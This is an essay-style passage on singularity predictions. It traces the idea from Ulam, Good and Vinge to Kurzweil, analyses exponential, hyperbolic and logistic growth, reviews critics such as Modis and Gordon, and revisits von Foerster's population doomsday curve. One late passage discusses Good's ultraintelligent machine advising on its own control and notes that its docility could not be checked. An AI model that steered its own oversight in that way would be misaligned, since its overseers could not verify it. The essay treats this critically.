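# The technological singularity as a prediction, and the claim that AI would become an oracle

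## What singularity predictions say and where they came from

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which technological change becomes so fast, or so different in kind, that past experience no longer helps people predict what comes next. Mathematicians, engineers and futurists have predicted such a point since the 1950s, and most of them have expected machine intelligence to cause it. This prediction often comes with another, that machines will answer questions so much better than people do that people will treat them as the ancients treated an oracle, acting on answers they can neither check nor work out themselves. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) applies the word "oracle" to present-day chatbots. A search engine lists competing sources for the user to compare, whereas a chatbot merges them into a single response, and the user may then stop judging authority at all. *Epistemic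 Deference to AI* (2025) uses a more careful term, "artificial epistemic authority", for an AI system whose relationship to its user is roughly that of a doctor to a patient. A user defers to such a system by adopting its answer in place of their own.

Neither prediction entails the other. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks the singularity has the earmarks of an urban legend, yet he fears "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". That fear applies to calculators, satellite navigation and diagnostic software, and doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Conversely, machines might rapidly transform technology without anyone consulting them, or people might enhance their own brains and not need an outside authority. Both predictions assume that machines can outdo people at intellectual work, but the singularity concerns the pace of invention, while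 the oracle claim concerns what people do with the machines' answers.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered the subject through Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann*, a memorial article for a fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and the changes it makes in human life. The acceleration, Ulam wrote, seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. This is Ulam's summary of the conversation, published after von Neumann's death, and it doesn't mention thinking machines, a mechanism or a date. In complex analysis, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, but nobody can now say whether von Neumann meant anything so exact.

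The British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, developed an idea from a 1983 magazine column and called the arrival of superhuman intelligence "the Singularity", a point where "our models must be discarded". The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), predicted that it would happen in 2045, based on a "law of accelerating returns", the claim that the pace of technological evolution rises exponentially.

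*Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge's list of his own writings, gives the 1983 column in *Omni* magazine as his first piece in print on the subject. Vinge knew Ulam's report and noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. Later writers who cite von Neumann as the founder of the prediction therefore take the name and the idea of a break from him, but add the idea of superhuman machines.

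Prasad (2019), in *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis*, proposes an earlier founder, the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet, on the basis of what is now called the jury theorem. Suppose each member of a group independently judges whether a statement is true, and each has the same probability, greater than one half, of being right. The larger the group, the more likely the majority is to be right. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time in a group of three and about 98% of the time in a group of 101. Prasad reads Condorcet as describing a virtuous circle in which better collective judgement improves schooling, which makes individuals more reliable, and medicine, which makes them more numerous, and both effects improve collective judgement again. This feedback resembles the one Good described, but it follows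 a different curve. Because a probability can never exceed 1, what Prasad calls "Condorcet's singularity" is an approach to a ceiling.

Fiction writers described self-improving machines before engineers did. In Campbell's (1932) story *The Last Evolution*, published in *Amazing Stories*, machines facing an alien invasion design a superintelligent machine, which leads to a series of even more sophisticated ones. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a history of such ideas, also describes Campbell's 1935 story *The Machine*, where a thinking machine improves itself, provides for everyone, and leaves the planet because its dependants have lost their abilities and begun to treat it as a god. This story combines the singularity with the prediction that AI would become an oracle. In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people depend entirely on a machine that maintains itself, though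 Forster says little about it improving. Alan Turing was closer to Good in date and profession. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes his 1951 remark that once machine thinking had started, it "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers".

### Three meanings of one word

By 2007 the word "singularity" covered several ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, sorted them into three schools in an essay that year on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, and described a modest core claim and a strong claim for each.

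| Meaning | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely | Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Event horizon | Minds cleverer than ours will make a future that differs from the present in kind | Only an equally clever mind could foresee what such a mind will do, so the future after its creation is wholly unpredictable | Vinge |
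| Intelligence explosion | Minds that can improve minds close a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges far past the human level before physics stops it | Good, Yudkowsky |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims, as Yudkowsky points out, tend to contradict one another. The clearest case is a forecast for 2099 that, like Kurzweil's, extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of machines smarter than people. On Vinge's view, extrapolation stops at that arrival because the forecaster would have to outguess a superior mind. On Good's view, the curve should bend sharply upward there, because chip designers would then think at the speed of chips and a trend set by human designers would no longer apply. The horizon claim also conflicts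 with the explosion claim, because if nothing about the later period is predictable, a rapid climb to superintelligence isn't predictable either.

The strong horizon claim implies less than its wording suggests. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, arguing that anyone who could predict its moves would have to play at its level. He is right about the moves, but a spectator who cannot predict any of them may still have good reason to expect Deep Blue to win. People can therefore know something about the results a superior mind will achieve without knowing its methods. In practice, Vinge takes a weaker position than the strong claim. He extrapolates hardware trends up to the singularity to estimate when it will happen, and for what comes afterwards he offers what he admits are analogies, mainly to the rise of humans among the animals.

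In *The Singularity Controversy*, the computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016) concluded that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration means a rising rate of growth in some quantity, such as computation per dollar or economic output. Discontinuity means a turning point in history, which Eden compares to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which no outside observer can see. Superintelligence means minds so far beyond ours that measures such as IQ lose their meaning. Eden adds that the accounts disagree about whether these minds will be machines, a scenario writers usually fear, or people who have merged with their technology, which they usually welcome.

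The three-part definition is useful because a critic can accept some parts and reject others. According to Eden, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies the discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale the next increase in complexity need not matter more than earlier ones did. The definition also excludes the conversation that gave the subject its name, since Ulam's report of it describes acceleration and a discontinuity but no superintelligence. The definition doesn't specify how acceleration and discontinuity are related. Only some steep curves end in a discontinuity, though popular accounts often draw a steep curve and treat the discontinuity as its natural end.

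### Three growth curves

Let A be a measure of technology that equals 1 at year 0. In each example below, A first doubles in almost exactly one year.

| Growth | Formula | Values | Eventual course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | A(t) = 2ᵗ | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 at years 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Grows without limit, finite at every date |
| Hyperbolic | A(t) = 2/(2 − t) | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 at years 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | Passes every finite value before year 2 |
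| Logistic | A(t) = 100/(1 + 99 × 2⁻ᵗ) | 1, 2.0, 3.9, 7.5, 13.9 at years 0, 1, 2, 3, 4; 91 at year 10 | Levels off towards 100 |

The doubling times explain the difference. Exponential growth takes a year for every doubling, so infinitely many doublings take infinite time. The hyperbola takes a year for the first doubling, half a year for the next, then a quarter, and 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into two years, and at year 2 the formula divides by zero. Mathematicians call that point a singularity. Of these three curves, only the hyperbola has one. The logistic curve, or S-curve, tracks the exponential closely at first, so the two are hard to tell apart from early data, but once the logistic curve passes 50 it never doubles again.

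*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) derives such curves from how the speed of improvement depends on the level already reached. In the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, A is the level, dA/dt is the speed, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly the level affects the speed. When r is 1, doubling the level doubles the speed, and growth is exponential. When r is greater than 1, doubling the level more than doubles the speed, and growth reaches a singularity. (The hyperbola in the table has r = 2 and k = ½.) The logistic curve comes from subtracting a term for crowding from the exponential equation. This term is negligible at first but nearly halts growth close to the ceiling.

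But growth can be faster than exponential without producing a singularity. Ord gives the example dA/dt = A log A, whose solution is a double exponential, meaning its exponent also grows exponentially. One such series runs 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 at years 0 to 4. Its doubling times shrink only about as fast as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, and these times add up without limit, so A never becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil's law, in which the pace rises exponentially, doesn't produce a mathematical singularity either.

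People use "singularity" much more loosely outside mathematics. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that writers now use "Singularity" for the outcome of any rapid rise in machine intelligence, whether or not the growth curve has a mathematical singularity. They trace the hyperbolic version for self-improving AI to Ray Solomonoff in 1985, and observe that friction in finite systems typically bends growth into an S-curve long before the critical date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The hyperbola can be defended on the grounds that it might fit for a while, and that it climbs so steeply that even a short period could cover many orders of magnitude. On this reading, the singular date is the point where the model must fail, and the formula does not show what replaces it.

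### What would make the prediction a forecast

A prediction of this kind becomes a forecast when it has a defined event, a date or a probability, and some way to tell that it failed. The remark Ulam reported has none of these. Ulam also credits von Neumann with political forecasts that had them, and he checked those forecasts against events. The ones about the approach of the Second World War were mostly right, but the calamity von Neumann thought extremely likely soon after the war never came.

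In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Vinge was more specific about dates. Enthusiasts had been promising machine intelligence within thirty years for thirty years, so Vinge gave calendar years instead, and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also described what people would see if the prediction failed. Hardware performance would level off early in the new century because nobody could automate the design work, and the machines, however powerful, would never "wake up". Kurzweil's dates are as firm as Vinge's, but some of the events he predicts are clearer than others. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil as expecting AI by 2029 to "do everything that any human being can do", which observers could test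 task by task. By 2045, he expects merging with machines to "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold", but there is no accepted scale for measuring that.

Probability forecasts are hard to check against a single outcome. A forecaster who gives an event a 60% chance may have been right about the odds even if it does not happen. Testing those odds takes many forecasts, because about sixty in every hundred such events should occur. A singularity is supposed to happen only once, so the practical remedy is to forecast the steps towards it.

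Economic models offer one way to define such a step. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines a software-driven explosion as a state in which AI progress raises the growth rate of technology at a sustained proportional rate, with certain other inputs to the model fixed. A rise in annual growth from 10% to 20% and then to 40% would suggest such an explosion, and the definition doesn't require growth to become infinite. But the definition concerns the long run, and no finite record can prove that an acceleration will last, so a forecaster would still have to name a growth rate and a number of years.

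People who announce that the singularity has already arrived need to define the event as much as those who predict it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", but he described a continuing exponential with no single tipping point, so a doubter has no specific event to check for.

The oracle prediction is also hard to define, because people can rely on a machine to different degrees. People who accept a calculator's answer defer to it, but they depend on it only if they have lost the skill to do the sum on paper or their employer no longer allows the time. Anyone predicting machine authority would have to specify whether they mean deference or dependence, on what questions, and for how many people. The prediction would be wrong if people kept overruling the machine when they disagreed with it.

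## The argument that accelerating trends fix a date

Kurzweil's prediction of 2045 is the best-known attempt to date a singularity from historical records. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) begins with evolution. Each stage of evolution produces methods that help create the next, so each stage tends to take less time than the one before. Cells took billions of years to appear and *Homo sapiens* only hundreds of thousands. Kurzweil treats technology as continuing this process, since engineers use today's tools to build tomorrow's. He estimates that the rate at which they replace one fundamental approach with another doubles about every ten years. If so, the twenty-first century would contain nearly 15,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Kurzweil's figure is 20,000 because he thinks the doubling is speeding up.

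Kurzweil (2005) argues in *The Singularity Is Near* that most forecasters miss exponential growth because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. He gives the example of biochemists who in 1990 had spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and doubted that anyone could finish in fifteen years. At constant speed, the job would have taken 10,000 years. If output doubled every year, they would have finished about 1% after seven years and the whole genome after fourteen.

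### Computing power per dollar

The best evidence for the law comes from computing. Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers. They range from the mechanical tabulators of the 1890 US census to machines built from relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. By his count, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. Moore's law covers only the last of these five technologies, so the trend is older than the microchip and didn't depend on it.

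Kurzweil accepts that no single technology can improve exponentially forever. Each follows an S-curve, and he expected Moore's law to end by 2019. But when one technology stalls, engineers have a strong reason to develop another, and the replacement starts a new S-curve as the old one flattens. This had happened four times by 2001. He proposed three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, as the sixth technology. Nanotubes have not displaced silicon, and most of the later gains came from silicon chips that do many calculations in parallel. This is evidence against his guess about the successor, but hardly against his broader claim that engineers would find some way to continue.

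His mathematical model is simple enough to state in full. Let V be computing power per dollar, W the stock of knowledge about building computers, and N the amount people spend on computation. Power is proportional to knowledge, so V = aW. Knowledge accumulates in proportion to the computing power available, so dW/dt = bV. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = abW, which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then lets spending grow exponentially too, N = eᶜᵗ, and multiplies it in:

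dW/dt = ab eᶜᵗ W, so W = W₀ exp[(ab/c)(eᶜᵗ − 1)]

This is a double exponential, so W is finite at every date. (The solution printed in the essay has t² in the exponent, which grows more slowly, but the equations do yield the double exponential that Kurzweil describes.)

The model depends on two assumptions. The first is that each new piece of knowledge adds as much power as the last, which the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen disputed with his idea of a "complexity brake". The second is that spending on computation grows exponentially without limit. Spending can grow this way for decades while computing is a small part of the economy, but it cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely.

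### From the curves to 2029 and 2045

To predict human-level AI from hardware trends, Kurzweil needs an estimate of how much the brain computes. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection, which makes 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. On his curve, $1,000 buys that much computing power around 2023. If computing power doubles every year, a tenfold error in the estimate moves the date by only a little over three years.

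Hardware of this power is, in Kurzweil's words, "a necessary but not sufficient condition", so he needs a separate forecast for software. In 2005 he expected the software to come mainly from copying the brain. The resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, and researchers had models of about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. Kurzweil expected effective models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He expected computers to pass the Turing test, in which a machine must be indistinguishable from a person in written conversation, a few years later, by 2029.

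The later date needs more steps, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs from the book. By the early 2030s, the computing capacity produced each year would roughly equal that of all human brains. Kurzweil does not call this a singularity because it would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. He puts the threshold in the mid-2040s, when $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second and the world would spend about $1 trillion a year on computation, adding 10³⁵ calculations per second of capacity annually. Ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each total 10²⁶, so one year's production would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. The factor of a billion is a judgement about how much change counts as a singularity. The curves have no special feature at that level, and a forecaster who chose a factor of a thousand would get an earlier date from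 the same data.

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil reaffirmed both dates and reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005. This is an enormous gain, and critics who expected the trend to end with Moore's law were wrong. But it amounts to between 13 and 14 doublings in about eighteen years, or one every sixteen months, which is the doubling time Kurzweil now gives. In 2001 he had put the doubling time at a year and expected it to shrink. His 2001 curve implies growth of about 220,000-fold over the same period, about twenty times what he found.

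On the 2001 curve, computing power per dollar would grow about 225 million-fold between 2023 and 2045. At a steady sixteen months per doubling, the same gain would take 37 years, until 2060. Extra spending could close part of the gap, but closing all of it by 2045 would require some 2,400 times the planned trillion dollars, or roughly twenty times the world's present annual output. The data since 2005 therefore support exponential growth but count against the second, faster exponential, on which the 2045 date depends. Kurzweil has kept that date but reduced the expansion of intelligence he predicts for it from a billionfold to "many millions-fold".

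### Moravec's hardware argument

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, reached similar dates by estimating the brain's computing power differently. In *Mind Children* (1988) and the essay *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), he started from the retina, the one piece of nervous tissue whose function engineers could already imitate. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed around 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes a million × 10 × 100, or one billion, instructions per second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brings the estimate to 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Moravec expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s.

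Moravec's figure is 200 times smaller than Kurzweil's. If computing power doubles every year, the two estimates differ by less than eight years, which is close agreement for two such rough methods. It is harder to say whether a computer with the brain's speed would have anything like its abilities. Moravec thought that AI researchers had lacked computing power more than ideas, and that software would improve as hardware did. He argued that AI programs had improved little from the 1960s to the 1980s because researchers kept working on machines that executed about a million instructions per second, and that programs got better once faster machines became affordable.

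The assumption looks stronger now than it did at the time, when critics could easily object that nobody knew what program to run on the faster machine. Large language models learn from text, and researchers made them far more capable by training them with more computing power, without first discovering how the brain works. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that computers would learn to read and then absorb the world's literature, but he considered reverse engineering the brain "the most compelling scenario". Engineers' success with a different method supports Moravec's general point that plentiful computing makes many approaches workable. It does not show that 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁶ is the right threshold, because a machine that learns differently from a brain may need much more or much less computation.

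### A hyperbola that reached its date

One famous extrapolation of accelerating growth has just passed its deadline. In 1960 the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* entitled *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They had fitted a curve to estimates of world population over some two thousand years and obtained

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)⁰·⁹⁹

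where N is the number of people and t the year. Because the exponent is so close to 1, this is almost exactly the hyperbola of the previous section: each time the remaining years halve, the population roughly doubles. It becomes infinite at 2026.87, and 0.87 of the way through 2026 is 13 November.

The authors expected such a curve because people communicate and cooperate. A growing animal population runs short of food and space, but a larger human population might be better at overcoming its environment and so might grow even faster. Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), an article by the historian Alan MacEachern, quotes their conclusion that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death".

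The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates of the actual population.

| Year | Years to 2026.87 | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66.87 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 46.87 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 26.87 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 6.87 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For three decades after publication, the world had more people than the formula gives. According to MacEachern, population fell behind the formula around 1993, halfway to doomsday. But the growth rate had dropped below the required rate in the mid-1970s, almost twenty years earlier. The formula requires population to grow by 2.1% a year in 1980, 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. Actual growth peaked above 2% in the 1960s and then fell to about 1.8% in 1980, 1.3% in 2000 and 1% in 2020. Anyone who checked only the total population in the 1980s would have thought the model still worked, although its mechanism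 had already failed.

Growth slowed because people had fewer children, not because a shortage forced them to. Death rates had fallen quickly after the Second World War while birth rates stayed high. Birth rates then fell too, and the global rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at the Rockefeller University, as saying that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children".

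It would be unfair to treat the paper as just a failed prophecy. Cohen explained that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The paper gives the date a margin of plus or minus five and a half years, so the range runs from 2021 to 2032 and is still open. But the prediction can already be judged, because the margin covers only uncertainty about where the hyperbola ends. The range assumes that population follows a hyperbola, and that assumption failed.

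Von Foerster and his co-authors did not expect the population to become infinite either. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) is by Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who discussed the paper with von Foerster. Rocha says von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to act as a "people-stat", a thermostat for population, and wanted humanity to act before finite resources forced it to. Rocha was replying to Javier Birchenall's *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark* (2026), a reflection in *Science* on the model's innovation, successful projections and eventual failure. Rocha thinks Birchenall overlooks the irony of the original paper, whose larger point was that past data cannot predict a system that adapts.

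Kurzweil's curves never become infinite, so unlike the population curve, they need not fail at any particular date. But both forecasts combine a good fit to past data with an explanation based on feedback, and the population case shows that a good fit gives little assurance that the explanation will keep holding. The population formula matched two thousand years of history and the next thirty years. It failed when millions of couples, for reasons the equation left out, wanted fewer children than their grandparents had wanted.

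### Exponentials and S-curves

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis also thinks Kurzweil's curves will level off. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argues that natural growth follows a logistic curve, which is hard to tell from an exponential until it reaches about 13% of its ceiling, where the two differ by 15%. In the cases he examined, growth began to affect society seriously at 7% to 13% of the ceiling. If that holds generally, a technology that has just started to transform society can grow only another seven- to fourteen-fold, far short of the factors of millions and billions that Kurzweil needs.

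Kurzweil answers with the succession of technologies described above, in which each new S-curve takes over from the last. Modis replies that a series of small S-curves usually adds up to a large one, which also levels off. Chemists, for example, discovered the stable elements in four bursts over three centuries, until none were left. In his model, the small curves are longest in the middle of the large one and get shorter towards its end. Modis imagines a worker loading computers onto lorries who notices that the names on the boxes change three times as often as before. Kurzweil would take this as a sign of acceleration, but Modis would conclude that the technology is about 87% exhausted.

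Several of the ceilings Modis proposed have since been passed. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a chip to rise less than eightfold before Moore's law ended. The Intel processor he had in mind has about three billion, which implies a limit near 25 billion, but Nvidia's H100, a graphics chip released in 2022, has 80 billion. He wrote that internet use had reached its ceiling in the United States at 72% of the population and would not rise much above 67% in the European Union. Both figures are now above 90%. His opening example, US oil production, seemed to be well along its S-curve until drillers learned to extract oil from shale, which is just what Kurzweil means by a new technology taking over. Annual output passed its 1970 record in 2018.

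The weakness is inherent in the method, because a logistic curve's ceiling is very hard to estimate from early data. Modis may well be right that every real exponential ends. Kurzweil agrees, but places the limit on computation a couple of centuries away. They disagree about when the growth will end, and a curve that still looks exponential cannot settle that.

The dispute about the "knee" is easier to resolve. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was beginning to reach "the knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. Modis points out that an exponential has no knee. On a logarithmic scale it is a straight line, and on an ordinary scale the position of the apparent bend depends on the scale of the vertical axis. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, made the same objection. Hofstadter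 long doubted that machines would soon rival people, but in a 2023 interview he said that recent AI had shaken his core beliefs and that he feared it would soon eclipse humanity. His change of view about AI does not affect the mathematical objection.

### A chart that always points to now

Kurzweil's most widely reproduced chart, "Countdown to Singularity", plots major events in the history of life and technology, from the first cells to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how long it took until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line that descends towards the present.

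In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay in his online book The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly argued that such a chart will put the singularity in the present whenever someone draws it. Suppose a historian lists events that happened 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years ago. The gaps between them halve each time, from 4,000 years to 2,000 to 1,000. If the pattern continues, infinitely many events must fit between the last one listed and today. Any list with about as many entries for the last thousand years as for the several thousand before will produce this effect. Kelly imagined Benjamin Franklin drawing the chart in 1800 and finding the singularity due that year. He also noted that the blogger Kevin Drum had extended Kurzweil's line to the right and got a singularity in the present.

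Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" because a straight line can be projected into the future only on a linear time axis, and the axis here is logarithmic and ends at the present. He added that "singularity" refers to the event horizon of a black hole, not to a point of infinity. He also argued that smooth growth can have uneven consequences. The early internet's growth from 10,000 to 80,000 nodes interested only a few thousand scientists, while its growth from 10 million to 80 million changed ordinary life, although the curve had the same shape.

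He is right about the extension, and the internet example is a good one, but he concedes most of Kelly's point. If the chart cannot validly be extended, it cannot supply a date and is evidence only that events have come faster in the past. The date must then come from the computing curve and a separate judgement about what level of computing transforms the world. Kurzweil's books also give some support to Kelly's suspicion that the steep part moves along with the observer. In 2005 Kurzweil described the knee of the curve as just beginning, and in 2024 he wrote that "in the early 2020s we entered the sharply steepening part" of it.

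### Who chose the events?

Even the more modest claim, that events have come faster and faster, depends on who picks the events. Kurzweil anticipated this objection and plotted fifteen lists on one chart, including those of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists disagree about details, which thickens the line, but the combined data still show the same acceleration.

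Modis, who assembled the lists, thinks less of them. He says only twelve of the fifteen were independent. One arrived without dates, so he added them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. The other twelve lists influenced him in both cases. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Sagan's was the only list that came with dates and covered the whole period from the Big Bang to the twentieth century.

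Even a larger and cleaner set of lists would favor recent events, a problem Modis raises about his own data. People remember recent events better than distant ones, and a friend had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet. Combining fifteen lists removes errors that differ between compilers, but not this bias, which they share because they all look back from the present. Some of the acceleration is surely real, since the interval between the first cells and the first animals was vastly longer than the whole of human history. But the effect of memory is greatest over the last few centuries, the part of the chart that matters most for dating a singularity.

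Modis nevertheless used the milestones for a test. He combined 302 events into 28 major milestones and assumed that all were equally important, defining importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next. Change per milestone had risen roughly exponentially up to 2000. If that continued, each milestone would bring about twice the change of the one before, so each interval would have to be about half as long to keep importance equal. New milestones would then occur in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and their number would become infinite soon afterwards. Change that grows exponentially with the number of milestones therefore grows hyperbolically in calendar time. A logistic curve fitted the same data slightly better and put the next milestones in 2033 and 2078.

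In 2012 Modis saw no candidate for the milestone due in 2009. Ten years later, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he reported that the milestones due by 2018 had not appeared either, and took this as confirmation that the singularity would not happen. The logistic forecast then ran into difficulty too, because Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts AI as a new milestone, about as important as the internet, that came at least eight years before that forecast had predicted one. He now expects the next around 2050 to 2052. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, still finds that the milestones since the domestication of fire fit a curve near its peak, so the flow of novelty may soon slow.

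Neither curve was very accurate. The exponential predicted several world-changing events by 2021, and the logistic predicted none before 2033. It is also unclear when the AI milestone took place. Someone compiling the list today could date it to 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and convinced many researchers that the method worked. Modis looked for a milestone in that same year and found none. If experts need a decade to recognise a milestone, the lack of recent ones on the list is weak evidence that progress has slowed.

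### The missing growth

Economists commonly use total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, as a sign of innovation. It does not depend on anyone's choice of milestones. If technology makes workers much more productive, output per hour should rise faster, but Robert Gordon, in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), found the opposite for most of the period Kurzweil describes. Total factor productivity in the United States grew by 1.89% a year between 1920 and 1970 but by only 0.64% a year between 1970 and 2014, while computers improved many millions of times over. Gordon argues that electricity, running water and the internal combustion engine changed almost everything people did, and could do so only once, while digital technology mainly changed entertainment, communication and the handling of information.

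In the 2001 version of his essay, Kurzweil argued that the US economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year and that its long-run growth rate would rise double exponentially. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, checked the claim for the years 2002 to 2024. Growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, during a housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

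In his 2024 book, Kurzweil admits that measured productivity growth has slowed since the 1990s and calls it a puzzle. He argues that gross domestic product, the total market value of what an economy produces, leaves out most of the benefit of digital goods. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful than the computer his university bought for $3.1 million in 1963, but it adds only a few hundred dollars to output. Kurzweil also uses the hours Americans spend on social media, which are free to use, to estimate a benefit of more than $1 trillion a year, compared with about $36 billion in advertising revenue.

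The omission is real but too small to rescue the forecast. A trillion dollars was about 5% of US output in 2019. Spread over the fifteen years in which social media became popular, it adds about a third of a percentage point to annual growth, which averaged roughly 2%. Other free services would add more, but they would have to be worth several times as much as social media to bring growth up to 3.5%. Earlier inventions such as antibiotics and electric light also brought uncounted benefits. FAI suggests a simpler explanation, that each improvement in computing is worth less to its buyers than the one before. If so, a computer can become a thousand times faster while its owner's life changes rather little, and a curve of computing power per dollar is a poor guide to when the world will become unrecognisable.

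## The argument that self-improving machines will bring a break

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on a trend. It begins with a definition, so nobody can refute it by showing that a curve has flattened. Vinge quoted the key passage from Good's 1965 paper, and the reasoning has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
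2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

The second step is hard to dispute, and the third follows from the first two. The serious doubts are about whether anyone can build the first machine and how long the fourth step can keep repeating.

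Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that writers who quote the passage usually leave out this condition. Yet the condition already makes the machine an adviser on its own control. Good expected people to ask the machine for the answer rather than work it out themselves, and then to act on advice about a subject it understood far better than they did. Such advice is reliable only if the machine is already docile, and the condition includes no way to check that.

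Good had been giving machines this role for some years. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he expected people to hand all the problems of science and technology over to them. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he called them "futuristic oracles" that could make useful political and economic suggestions. He wanted there to be only one eventually, controlled by the United Nations, because rival machines might come into conflict. He guessed that the date would be 1978.

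In the 1962 essay, Good also explains why he expected the step from human to superhuman intelligence to be short. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but spent only about a million of them on human forms. He inferred that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought engineers could then build one with the intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. By 1965 he had raised his estimate, but still expected ultraintelligence to cost only twice as much as ordinary human ability. His inference from evolution is shaky, because what took evolution longest is not necessarily what engineers find hardest. Computers beat the world chess champion decades ago, when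 no robot could cross rough ground as well as a lizard.

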